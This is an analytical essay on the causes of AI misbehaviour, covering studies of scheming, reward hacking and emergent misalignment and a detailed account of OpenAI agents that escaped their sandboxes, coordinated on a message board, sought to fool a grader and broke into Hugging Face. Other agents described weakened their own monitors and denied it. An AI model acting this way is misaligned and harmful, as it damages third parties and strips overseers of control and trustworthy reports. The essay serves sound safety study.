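Here $p$ is the chance of the unwanted act, $b$ sets a starting level for each model and setting, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. The left-hand side is the odds. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or 50 percent to 67 percent. Two such features together would raise 1 percent to about 4 percent, and 50 percent to 80 percent.

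The four features with the largest effects were giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict with that goal, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult humans. Two of these are strategic and two are not. Similarly, strategic features overall accounted for slightly over half of what the equation could explain, and for most models the share was between 30 and 70 percent. Where a goal or a conflict had a sizable effect, it raised the rate of unwanted acts in 92 percent of cases, across many models and settings. So these are real regularities, much like the link between cold weather and damaged O-rings.

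Knowing what triggers an act doesn't reveal why the trigger works. In one setting, a user tells the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The most recent Claude models almost always sent it unless their goal conflicted with the company's. When Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, so the failures weren't necessarily sabotage by a model with its own agenda. For this reason, the researchers avoid the word "misaligned" and write of "unsanctioned behaviour".

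The first versions of the settings typically produced no unwanted acts, so the researchers kept revising them until some appeared. This method can make a feature seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose someone revises a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then takes the threat out. The rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the revisions stopped at a version that happened to give a high rate with the threat in place. The institute's researchers reduced this problem by trying each revision on random combinations of features and random models. They couldn't remove a second problem, which is that the scenarios were built to provoke the unwanted act, so its rate of 21 percent across all trials is no guide to ordinary use. Some Claude models also showed signs of recognizing the tests.

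### Editing the prompt

The institute's researchers picked features of a situation and measured how each one affected behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from odd behavior in response to real users' requests and searched for whatever had set it off. Another AI model did the searching:

1. The model under study answers each request 30 times.
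2. The investigating model reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
3. It edits the request in 5 to 15 different ways and collects a new batch of answers each time.
4. A separate judge checks how well the results support the explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short program function. The function took two numbers named "max" and "min", and given 10 and 2, it would return values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the calculation.

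Other cases look more like misconduct. One model invented a file name when it needed a file that didn't exist. Its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text", which left it no room to report the problem. When that instruction was removed, the model said the file was missing. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

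An investigation costs one or two dollars and doesn't require the typing practice that Fritz Hager needed to reproduce Malfunction 54. By this measure, the causes of a language model's behavior are far easier to find than those of many engineering anomalies, because the investigator can repeat the event at will without breaking anything.

The method is poorly suited to finding the causes of rare but dangerous misbehavior, because the investigator considered only behavior that occurred in at least 30 percent of answers. If an agent did something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 30 would have a 0.3 percent chance of including an example. When building a test set, Karvonen and colleagues also excluded cases with no concrete mechanism, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. They report that more capable models produced fewer cases with a concrete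 cause. They treat only the measured effects of the edits as fact, since many of the investigator's explanations are probably wrong in part.

### Turning a feature up and down

Both kinds of experiment described so far can be done without looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out what the bad advice had changed. While a model runs, its state at each point is a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that learns to break each list into a few active components from a very large set. Each component, or feature, corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of possible states, and some features correspond to ideas a person can recognize.

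They compared 2.1 million features before and after the training and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen. A rise is only a correlation, as fever is with infection. To test for cause, they changed the model's state directly, a method called steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original state and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push it. The researchers used a positive $\alpha$ to turn a feature up in ordinary GPT-4o and check whether it began to misbehave, and a negative $\alpha$ to turn the feature down in a misaligned version and check whether it stopped. They kept the push weak enough that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent, because a broken model can produce almost anything.

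Ten features passed. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers also mentioned a new character in their chains of thought, such as a "bad boy persona".

This is strong evidence that the feature helps to produce the misbehavior. The researchers chose these ten features out of 1,000 because steering them worked, so part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The stronger part is that the same features worked in several misaligned models. The toxic persona's activity also distinguished misaligned models from well-behaved ones, and sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the models' answers did. This is a modest step from a causal account toward failure physics.

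In January 2026, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* called control by internal features "the most plausible hypothesis" for emergent misalignment. Steering shows that the persona feature drives the bad answers, but it doesn't explain why a few thousand pieces of insecure code should strengthen that feature. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Whether those examples removed the cause or only hid it would matter to someone deciding on the model's release.

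The method may also work best on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI model three tools for reading the internal states of other models, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change a behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but in one analysis of the tool that produces written descriptions, only 0.6 percent of the cases with a real effect included a statement that one caused the other. Narrow training leaves conspicuous traces inside a model, such as an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a model misbehaves without such training, the cause is often just a phrase in the prompt, which one would expect to find represented inside the model anyway. The test excluded steering,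 so it is stronger evidence against reading a model's internal states than against intervening on them.

### Four general accounts

Researchers would like something more general than a list of triggers. Four broad accounts are in circulation.

The first is the pursuit of reward. A model that scored well in training by taking shortcuts keeps taking them elsewhere. This account predicts misbehavior where a shortcut would score well, or where the task resembles one on which a shortcut scored well before. It fits the deception that followed training on reward hacks. It also has some support from real incidents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, describes the OpenAI agents that first began communicating with one another as models that "were already reward hackers". But by itself this account doesn't explain the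 antifreeze muffins well, because nobody had rewarded the model for anything similar.

Another possibility is that models adopt characters. A model learns from its training text to write like many sorts of people, and fine-tuning or a prompt can make one sort more likely. If models do this, bad conduct should spread to unrelated subjects, and should depend on what the training examples imply about the person speaking. For example, a teacher who writes insecure code on request is a different sort of person from a programmer who inserts it without saying so. The results from Betley's group and from OpenAI fit this account closely. It does much less to explain the misread "max" and "min", because that error doesn't involve a character.

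Another possible explanation is that a model misbehaves when doing so would serve its goals, which may be its own or taken from its instructions. Staying in operation would be one such goal, because a model that has been shut down can't achieve any others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers his tracks. OpenAI found behavior consistent with this in controlled tests of several companies' models, but said it had no evidence that its released models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

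If a model pursues goals, its behavior should depend on whether its actions will work. In the UK institute's experiments, conflicts over goals had large effects, as expected of such a model, and so did threats of replacement, though less consistently. But whether the unwanted act would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models responded more to the striking parts of the story than to the consequences of their acts. They add that their scenarios described conflicts and threats in paragraphs but often gave only a line to whether the act would succeed, so the models may have overlooked that line.

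The last account, which researchers sometimes call the "hot mess" view, is that misbehavior is mostly incoherent error. In this view, the model loses track of what it is doing, misreads an instruction or makes a wrong choice, and does something else the next time. Evans similarly described the insecure-code models' answers as sometimes nice, sometimes malicious and "not coherent".

### Measuring incoherence

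Statisticians have a standard way to separate a consistent error from a scattered one. If $y$ is the correct result and $Y$ is what a model produces on repeated runs of the same task, then

$$E\big[(Y-y)^2\big] = \big(E[Y]-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The left-hand side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average result is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a program has 10 faults and an agent has to count them. An agent that always reports 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. An agent that reports 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The share of error that comes from variance can then measure incoherence. Error should come mostly from bias in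 a model that is pursuing a wrong goal and mostly from variance in a muddled one.

This is a sensible measure for errors of degree, but it misleads when the outcome is simply whether the model misbehaved. Score good behavior as 0 and misbehavior as 1, and let $p$ be the rate of misbehavior:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

If an agent misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of runs, the share of its error that comes from variance is $1-p$, whatever the cause. At a rate of 5 percent, 95 percent of the error counts as incoherence. All rare misbehavior looks incoherent on this measure, so an agent that sabotaged 5 percent of its runs would get the same result as one that blundered in 5 percent.

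The result also depends on which runs the researcher pools. For example, an agent might misbehave whenever it is threatened and never otherwise. If one run in twenty contains a threat, pooling the runs makes the agent look 95 percent incoherent, even though anyone who knows about the threats could predict its behavior perfectly. A fair measurement therefore has to repeat the same situation many times. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for a few of their models and settings, with 30 runs of each exact combination of features. Their equation, expanded to include more details of each setting, accounted on average for about half of the variation that the situation could in principle explain, though the share varied widely from case to case. Much of the apparent incoherence may therefore follow patterns that nobody has found yet.

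Some errors that look foolish follow a regular pattern. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a person who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Hu and colleagues argue that short distances and walking occur together so often in the training text that the association overrides the purpose of the trip. In a separate test on telling similar scientists apart, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent across eight model configurations. The models often gave the wrong name even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own. Missing knowledge and random scatter don't explain such errors, and explaining them doesn't require a bad character or a hidden goal.

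Nor does a high share of variance make an agent safe. A muddled agent with access to a company's database can still delete it.

### Where the predictions coincide

Each account does well on some evidence and badly on other evidence.

| Account | Misbehavior should be common when | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of reward | A shortcut scores well, or once did | More deception after training on reward hacks | Malicious answers that nobody rewarded |
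| Adoption of a character | Training or a prompt suggests a bad character | Insecure code does no broad harm when users ask for it to teach with | Errors set off by the names "max" and "min" |
| Pursuit of goals | The model has something to gain and can get it | Large effects of conflicts over goals | Little effect of whether the act would work |
| Incoherent error | Tasks are confusing, with no stable pattern | Different answers to the same question | Edits that cut an error from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30 |

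In the cases people most want to explain, different explanations often predict the same behavior. Suppose an agent can't repair a program, so it rewrites the tests to make them pass. Training may have rewarded this, or the model may be imitating a careless programmer. It may also have the goals of finishing its task and avoiding replacement, or it may have mistaken the tests for part of what it was supposed to repair. A single incident isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the agent's own explanation may not be reliable.

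*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, traces unwanted behavior by an internal OpenAI model to training that taught it to work for long periods without giving up. This cause is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the model had acquired a habit, the character of a very determined worker, or a goal that it would overcome obstacles to reach. These would lead to different behavior later. A habit should show up mainly in tasks like those the model trained on, while a goal could lead the model to use methods it had never practiced.

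The cause can also remain uncertain when a remedy works. OpenAI trained two of its models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. One model's rate of withholding or distorting relevant information fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, and the other's fell from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent. The training may have weakened a goal, strengthened an honest character, or taught the models to recognize tests. OpenAI warned that its models' growing ability to recognize tests could have affected the results.

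Järviniemi and colleagues show how an experiment could separate two explanations for the same behavior. Suppose a new model resists shutdown less often than an older one. It may care less about its own survival, or it may have become more reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. Both explanations fit the shutdown results, but they predict different behavior when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown, or when the experimenter varies whether interfering would make any difference. The researchers concede that they did not manage to turn their ideas about goals into an explicit model of how a language model makes decisions. Until someone does, supporters of the goal explanation can fit it to many results after the fact.

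The accounts may be compatible. OpenAI's experiment with o3-mini combined two of them, since it rewarded the model for wrong answers and the model seems to have acquired a character. Reward may explain what training selects for, and character or goals may describe what training produces.

### An unexplained case at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened systems meant to catch misbehavior and that one had then denied it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Although OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, full access to the models, and knowledge of how it had trained them, it wrote that it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

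TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* quotes two explanations that were under consideration, "benign overpersistence" and "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". CNA describes the first as overzealousness in following instructions. An overzealous agent would probably push aside any apparent obstacle to finishing its task, while an agent with a particular tendency to evade monitoring would probably treat a monitor differently from other obstacles.

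OpenAI planned three kinds of test but had announced no results when it made the disclosure. One kind, paired evaluations, would give agents two versions of a task that differ in one respect. For instance, the component in the way could be a monitor in one version and something equally inconvenient but unrelated to oversight in the other. If agents removed both equally often, overpersistence would be the better explanation. OpenAI also planned to restart the agents from the same point many times and see how they continued. If nearly every continuation ended with weaker monitoring, a random slip would be a poor explanation. If one in fifty did, the rate alone would not be enough to tell a slip from a rare but real tendency.

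The third plan was to probe the models' internal activity. Karvonen's results give some reason to expect less from this than from the paired tasks, because these agents were doing ordinary work and nobody had trained them on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers might well find that an agent's representation of the monitor was active when it weakened the monitor, but they would expect that whether the agent was trying to evade oversight or only trying to finish the job.

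## What did the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion mean to those who saw them?

OpenAI has disclosed far more about the Hugging Face intrusion than about the two agents that weakened its monitoring. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. They ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had noticed related behavior in late May.

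The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known security weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to measure how dangerous a model could be, so it had switched off safeguards that it applies to released products. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and collaborate. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

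OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package store, which could reach the internet.

### What the agents did, and what people saw

OpenAI's technical report traces the behavior to a training run on 8 May. OpenAI had unintentionally set an agent an impossible task: it had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the package store, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. They used a shared login that OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to break into anything.

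By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly through tips on the board. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI's repairs erased the board, but by 8 July agents had found another route to the internet and started a new board. About 1,200 agents used the new board over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

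OpenAI's staff saw only parts of this:

| Date | What they noticed | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board and a route to other machines | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
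| 5 July | The crash, and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the store | Incident responders and their leaders | Revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and rebuilt the store; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Security responders | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

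The connection came about almost by chance. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked the company to cancel them. Willison's (2026) favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is that Hugging Face had already canceled credentials on the list while dealing with its own break-in.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The people who responded on 27 June had known about the board eight days earlier.

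Nearly everything public about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* both draw on OpenAI's technical report, so they don't independently confirm it. OpenAI worded its main admission in two ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post that they "should have".

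### Four patterns

OpenAI says four patterns of misbehavior contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. To look for these patterns, it adjusted AI monitors to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, then used them to review records of agents' reasoning and actions. This kind of search can find patterns, but it can't show what would have happened without one of them.

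| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating, which made it more likely in July | Rewarded examples, and a rising rate of out-of-bounds probing in one training run | Correlation; OpenAI believes it "may have contributed" |
| Seemingly impossible tasks drove agents to the message board | Unsolved tasks dominated the discussion there | Correlation |
| Longer reasoning led to riskier behavior | Agents allowed to reason for longer used the board more | Correlation |
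| Unauthorized communication grew out of training in teamwork | Serious cases became more common in one training run | Stated belief, with a correlation behind it |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Their reasoning before and after they read messages | Observed sequences, with no comparison group |
| The instructions and software used in released products greatly reduce break-ins | A comparison with and without them | Experiment |

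In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent changed the time by taking control of its own machine, and OpenAI's training rewarded this too.

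These episodes probably made similar behavior more likely, but how much they contributed to the July events is unknown. To find out, OpenAI could train a second copy of the model without the tasks that rewarded break-ins and give it the same test, much as Betley's group compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code.

The figures on impossible tasks are more striking. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

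$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect either frustration with a hopeless task or extra time to come across the board. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it keeps working. Extra time could also explain why agents allowed to reason for longer used the board more. The two explanations would call for different remedies. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by keeping agents with solvable tasks running just as long, or by giving agents with hopeless tasks an acceptable way to give up.

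OpenAI believes that unauthorized communication arose because it had trained models to work in teams, and they kept communicating on tasks they were supposed to do alone. The evidence here is weaker. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

As for borrowed goals, OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognizing that nobody had authorized this. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part.

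After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from its released products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and because it changed the instructions and the software together, nobody can tell which mattered more. The result also doesn't favor any of the four patterns, because an instruction to stay within bounds could restrain a cheat, a stubborn worker or a follower equally well. But it identifies a change that would probably have made the intrusion much less likely, which is part of what a causal account requires.

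### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI asked two outside organizations to study the agents' behavior: METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their joint report, draws on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It differs from OpenAI's account on the motive for the attack.

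METR and Redwood found that within hours, well before the attack, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held off submitting the flags because they thought they would get caught. Their instructions had said they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and a published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect an automated grader that would read their records to check. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked, although OpenAI's blog post calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident.

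OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks. If they had, Hugging Face would have been spared the intrusion, but OpenAI would have had excellent scores that misrepresented its models' abilities, and less reason to investigate.

OpenAI's earlier scores may already have contained a clue. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. Yet OpenAI's models had failed to produce a correct answer to only 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models had found correct flags for dozens of tasks by unintended means and the grader had accepted them.

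METR and Redwood also looked at why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. About 60 percent mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the investigators warn that these motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had the flags.

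The investigators' findings support OpenAI's view of impossible tasks, since the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Their evidence on borrowed goals is more mixed. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, and some agents elsewhere in the project gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. But only 25 of the 100 recruits gave an assignment or a division of labor as a reason for joining, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, while 97 showed an interest in the grader. The board seems to have given most of the recruits a way to pursue a goal they already had.

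Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. In all the records, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. So the clearest warnings during the attack were in the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had automatic monitors that could read such reasoning but did not run them on these tests.

The outside investigation reveals little about OpenAI's staff. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and its agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behavior, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that this lost nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and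 asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates a crash. Forlini (2026) also notes, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't repeat the test and vary the wording.

### Was poor security the main cause?

A secure sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whatever they were trying to do. Much in OpenAI's own report supports blaming security. Many agents had the same login to a shared service that was connected to the internet. The monitors did not cover the tests in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off other safeguards. On 19 July agents took over a machine inside OpenAI through a weakness that was already public. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response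 Failure* (2026) likewise emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance.

Security failures explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why so many kept trying. In early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, but agents were back on the internet within about two days by another route. Even the developer of the package store didn't know about some of the weaknesses they used, so OpenAI could not have patched those in advance, though it could have kept a service that untrusted agents used off the internet. The hundredfold reduction came from changing the model's instructions and the software around it, without a stronger sandbox. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developers want, had failed as much as security had.

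The crash of Alaska 261 also had two causes, a lack of grease and the long interval between checks, and fixing either might have saved the aircraft. At OpenAI, poor security better explains why another company suffered the damage, but it doesn't explain the agents' behavior. Engineers can also fix poor security with more confidence. They know what cutting off a network connection does, but nobody yet knows which changes in training would make agents stop when a task is hopeless.

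### Normalized, misread or never passed on?

OpenAI's standard was that these agents should be isolated from one another and from the internet, and agents repeatedly violated it for two months. But there is no public evidence that the same people kept seeing the violations and grew used to them, as normalization of deviance would require.

The best-documented failure is that information did not reach the people who needed it. An internal team knew about the message board in late May and security responders knew about it on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described. OpenAI has not said whether anyone shared a summary of the May observations.

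The responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing, but on 27 June the on-call staff still decided to let the run continue, so missing information doesn't explain the decision. OpenAI has not given the staff's reasons. One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so an alert about network scanning may have looked like the test working as intended. Any burn on the shuttle's O-rings was an anomaly because gas was never supposed to reach them. By contrast, an agent in ExploitGym is supposed to attack something, so the responders had to recognize that it was attacking the wrong target.

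On 5 July, OpenAI's staff treated the signs as a security compromise and an infrastructure failure, and they fixed a real flaw. Their diagnosis was accurate but incomplete. The research model had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet existed, so erasing the board did not remove anything the model had learned from using it. AECL made a similar mistake when it redesigned the Therac-25's switches and declared the machine safe, although OpenAI, unlike AECL, had firm evidence that the part it repaired was faulty.

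One detail in the outside investigation does suggest normalization. Several OpenAI researchers told METR and Redwood that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this at the time and regarded it as something these models just did, that would be close to what Vaughan found at NASA, where frequent damage came to look like normal behavior of the joint. But they may have learned it from the searches after the intrusion, in which case it isn't evidence of what they had accepted beforehand.

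On present evidence, the main failure was that information did not reach the right people, and the misjudgment of 27 June made this worse. People may have come to treat the warning signs as normal, but this is unproven.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It made this estimate in hindsight, by running the monitors on old records. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, and the 27 June alert had reached people two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's new rule addresses this problem more directly, because it expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

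OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff responded, and its internal records could probably answer most of the question. An unanswered message from the May team would point to a communication failure, while a staff note that agents did this all the time would suggest that people had come to treat the behavior as normal. The decision of 27 June would look like a habit if the alert log shows that responders had already closed a string of similar alerts because no harm had followed, or like a misreading if the decision was the first of its kind. The approval to restart the tests on 7 July should show whether anyone who signed it had heard of the message board.

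To supplement the records, researchers could give security staff at other companies a disguised version of the evidence from 27 June and ask whether they would stop the run. Half would also receive the observations from late May. If many more people in that half chose to stop the run, the failure to pass on those observations probably mattered a great deal. If most people in both halves let it continue, better communication alone would not have been enough. The disguise would have to be good, because most people who do this work have now heard about the intrusion.

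## Does the lack of an agreed cause make misbehavior easier or harder to accept?

How OpenAI's security staff interpreted the alert on 27 June is not publicly known, but the company's larger decisions in 2026 about when to pause training, restart it or release a model are public, as are the reasons it gave. Those decisions, and a few by its rival Anthropic, are the best evidence so far on whether people accept an unexplained fault more readily than an explained one. One can reasonably argue that the lack of an explanation makes a fault easier to accept, makes it harder to accept, or matters very little.

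### No line to cross

An engineer who keeps a worn part in service has to decide how much wear is too much. Alaska Airlines had a wear limit of 0.040 inches, and although the airline relied on it too heavily, a mechanic could point to the number and ask for a new part. Nobody can measure a language model and find the amount of deception at which something breaks. Developers have to choose their own limit, and they can change it later because no physical law sets it. By this argument, misbehavior should be easier to accept than wear.

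OpenAI has proposed a limit of a different kind. In late 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If the model gives the fragments of text that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

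$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step. Perplexity also measures ability but doesn't measure conduct, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how often they deceive users. The proposal would therefore settle when a company has to produce evidence about its model, but someone would still have to decide how much misconduct to accept.

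People can also mistake a familiar label for an explanation. Someone who says that a paper clip broke from metal fatigue can predict what would happen if each bend were half as sharp. "Reward hacking" describes how an agent earned its score but doesn't support that kind of prediction. A manager who hears the phrase may still feel that they understand the incident. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies investigate each anomaly instead of simply assigning it to an existing category of risk.

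OpenAI used the label "persistence" for a model it withdrew from internal use in the summer of 2026, and it is better than most such labels. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI explained that earlier models would have stopped at the sandbox's limits, but it had trained this one to keep going. That roughly predicts which models will try to get out, but not how much of this training is too much, and it doesn't explain why the model followed the benchmark's instruction over OpenAI's.

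People can also dismiss an alarming result as a product of the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap made from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, never did. OpenAI adds that these figures come from test conditions without the usual safeguards against hacking and don't describe normal use. That caveat is true of both Astra's zero and Sol's 56 percent, but people who want to release a model have more reason to remember it when the result is bad.

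The best reply is that people do all of this with machines they could have understood. NASA raised its own erosion limit from zero to 0.090 inches. The crew at Macondo explained away a pressure reading that should have stopped them by calling it the bladder effect. Discounting is also sometimes correct. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, built their scenarios to provoke unwanted acts and warn against reading the rates as forecasts. So anyone making the argument has to show that people do these things more often when there is no agreed cause. People can probably at least keep doing them for longer, because there is often no quick way to check a claim about why a model misbehaved, whereas there was one for the heating pad at Yakima.

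### Alarm without a margin

The lack of an agreed cause may make misbehavior harder to accept. Physics also gave people false comfort, through figures such as NASA's "safety factor of three" and AECL's five orders of magnitude. A company that can't explain its model has no such figure to offer, so its staff may stay worried and stop.

Some of OpenAI's conduct fits. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the company's slowdown in August may be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee "roon" thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn the persistent model even though staff loved it and it was speeding up their research.

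But we can't tell from a pause alone what alarmed the people who ordered it. In August OpenAI gave two main reasons for pausing: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be an exceptionally capable hacker. Either would worry even a company that understood its models perfectly. OpenAI also paused in the case of the persistent model, where it believed it knew the cause.

Companies can also produce reassuring figures without a known failure physics. In tests using known tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59 percent, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior roughly half as often as Sol.

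These rates are arguably better evidence than the safety factor of three, because they measure the conduct people worry about. But they only compare a model with its predecessor, and both rates could be too high to tolerate. If each new model misbehaves half as often per task but customers give it three times as many tasks, incidents increase by 50% with every release.

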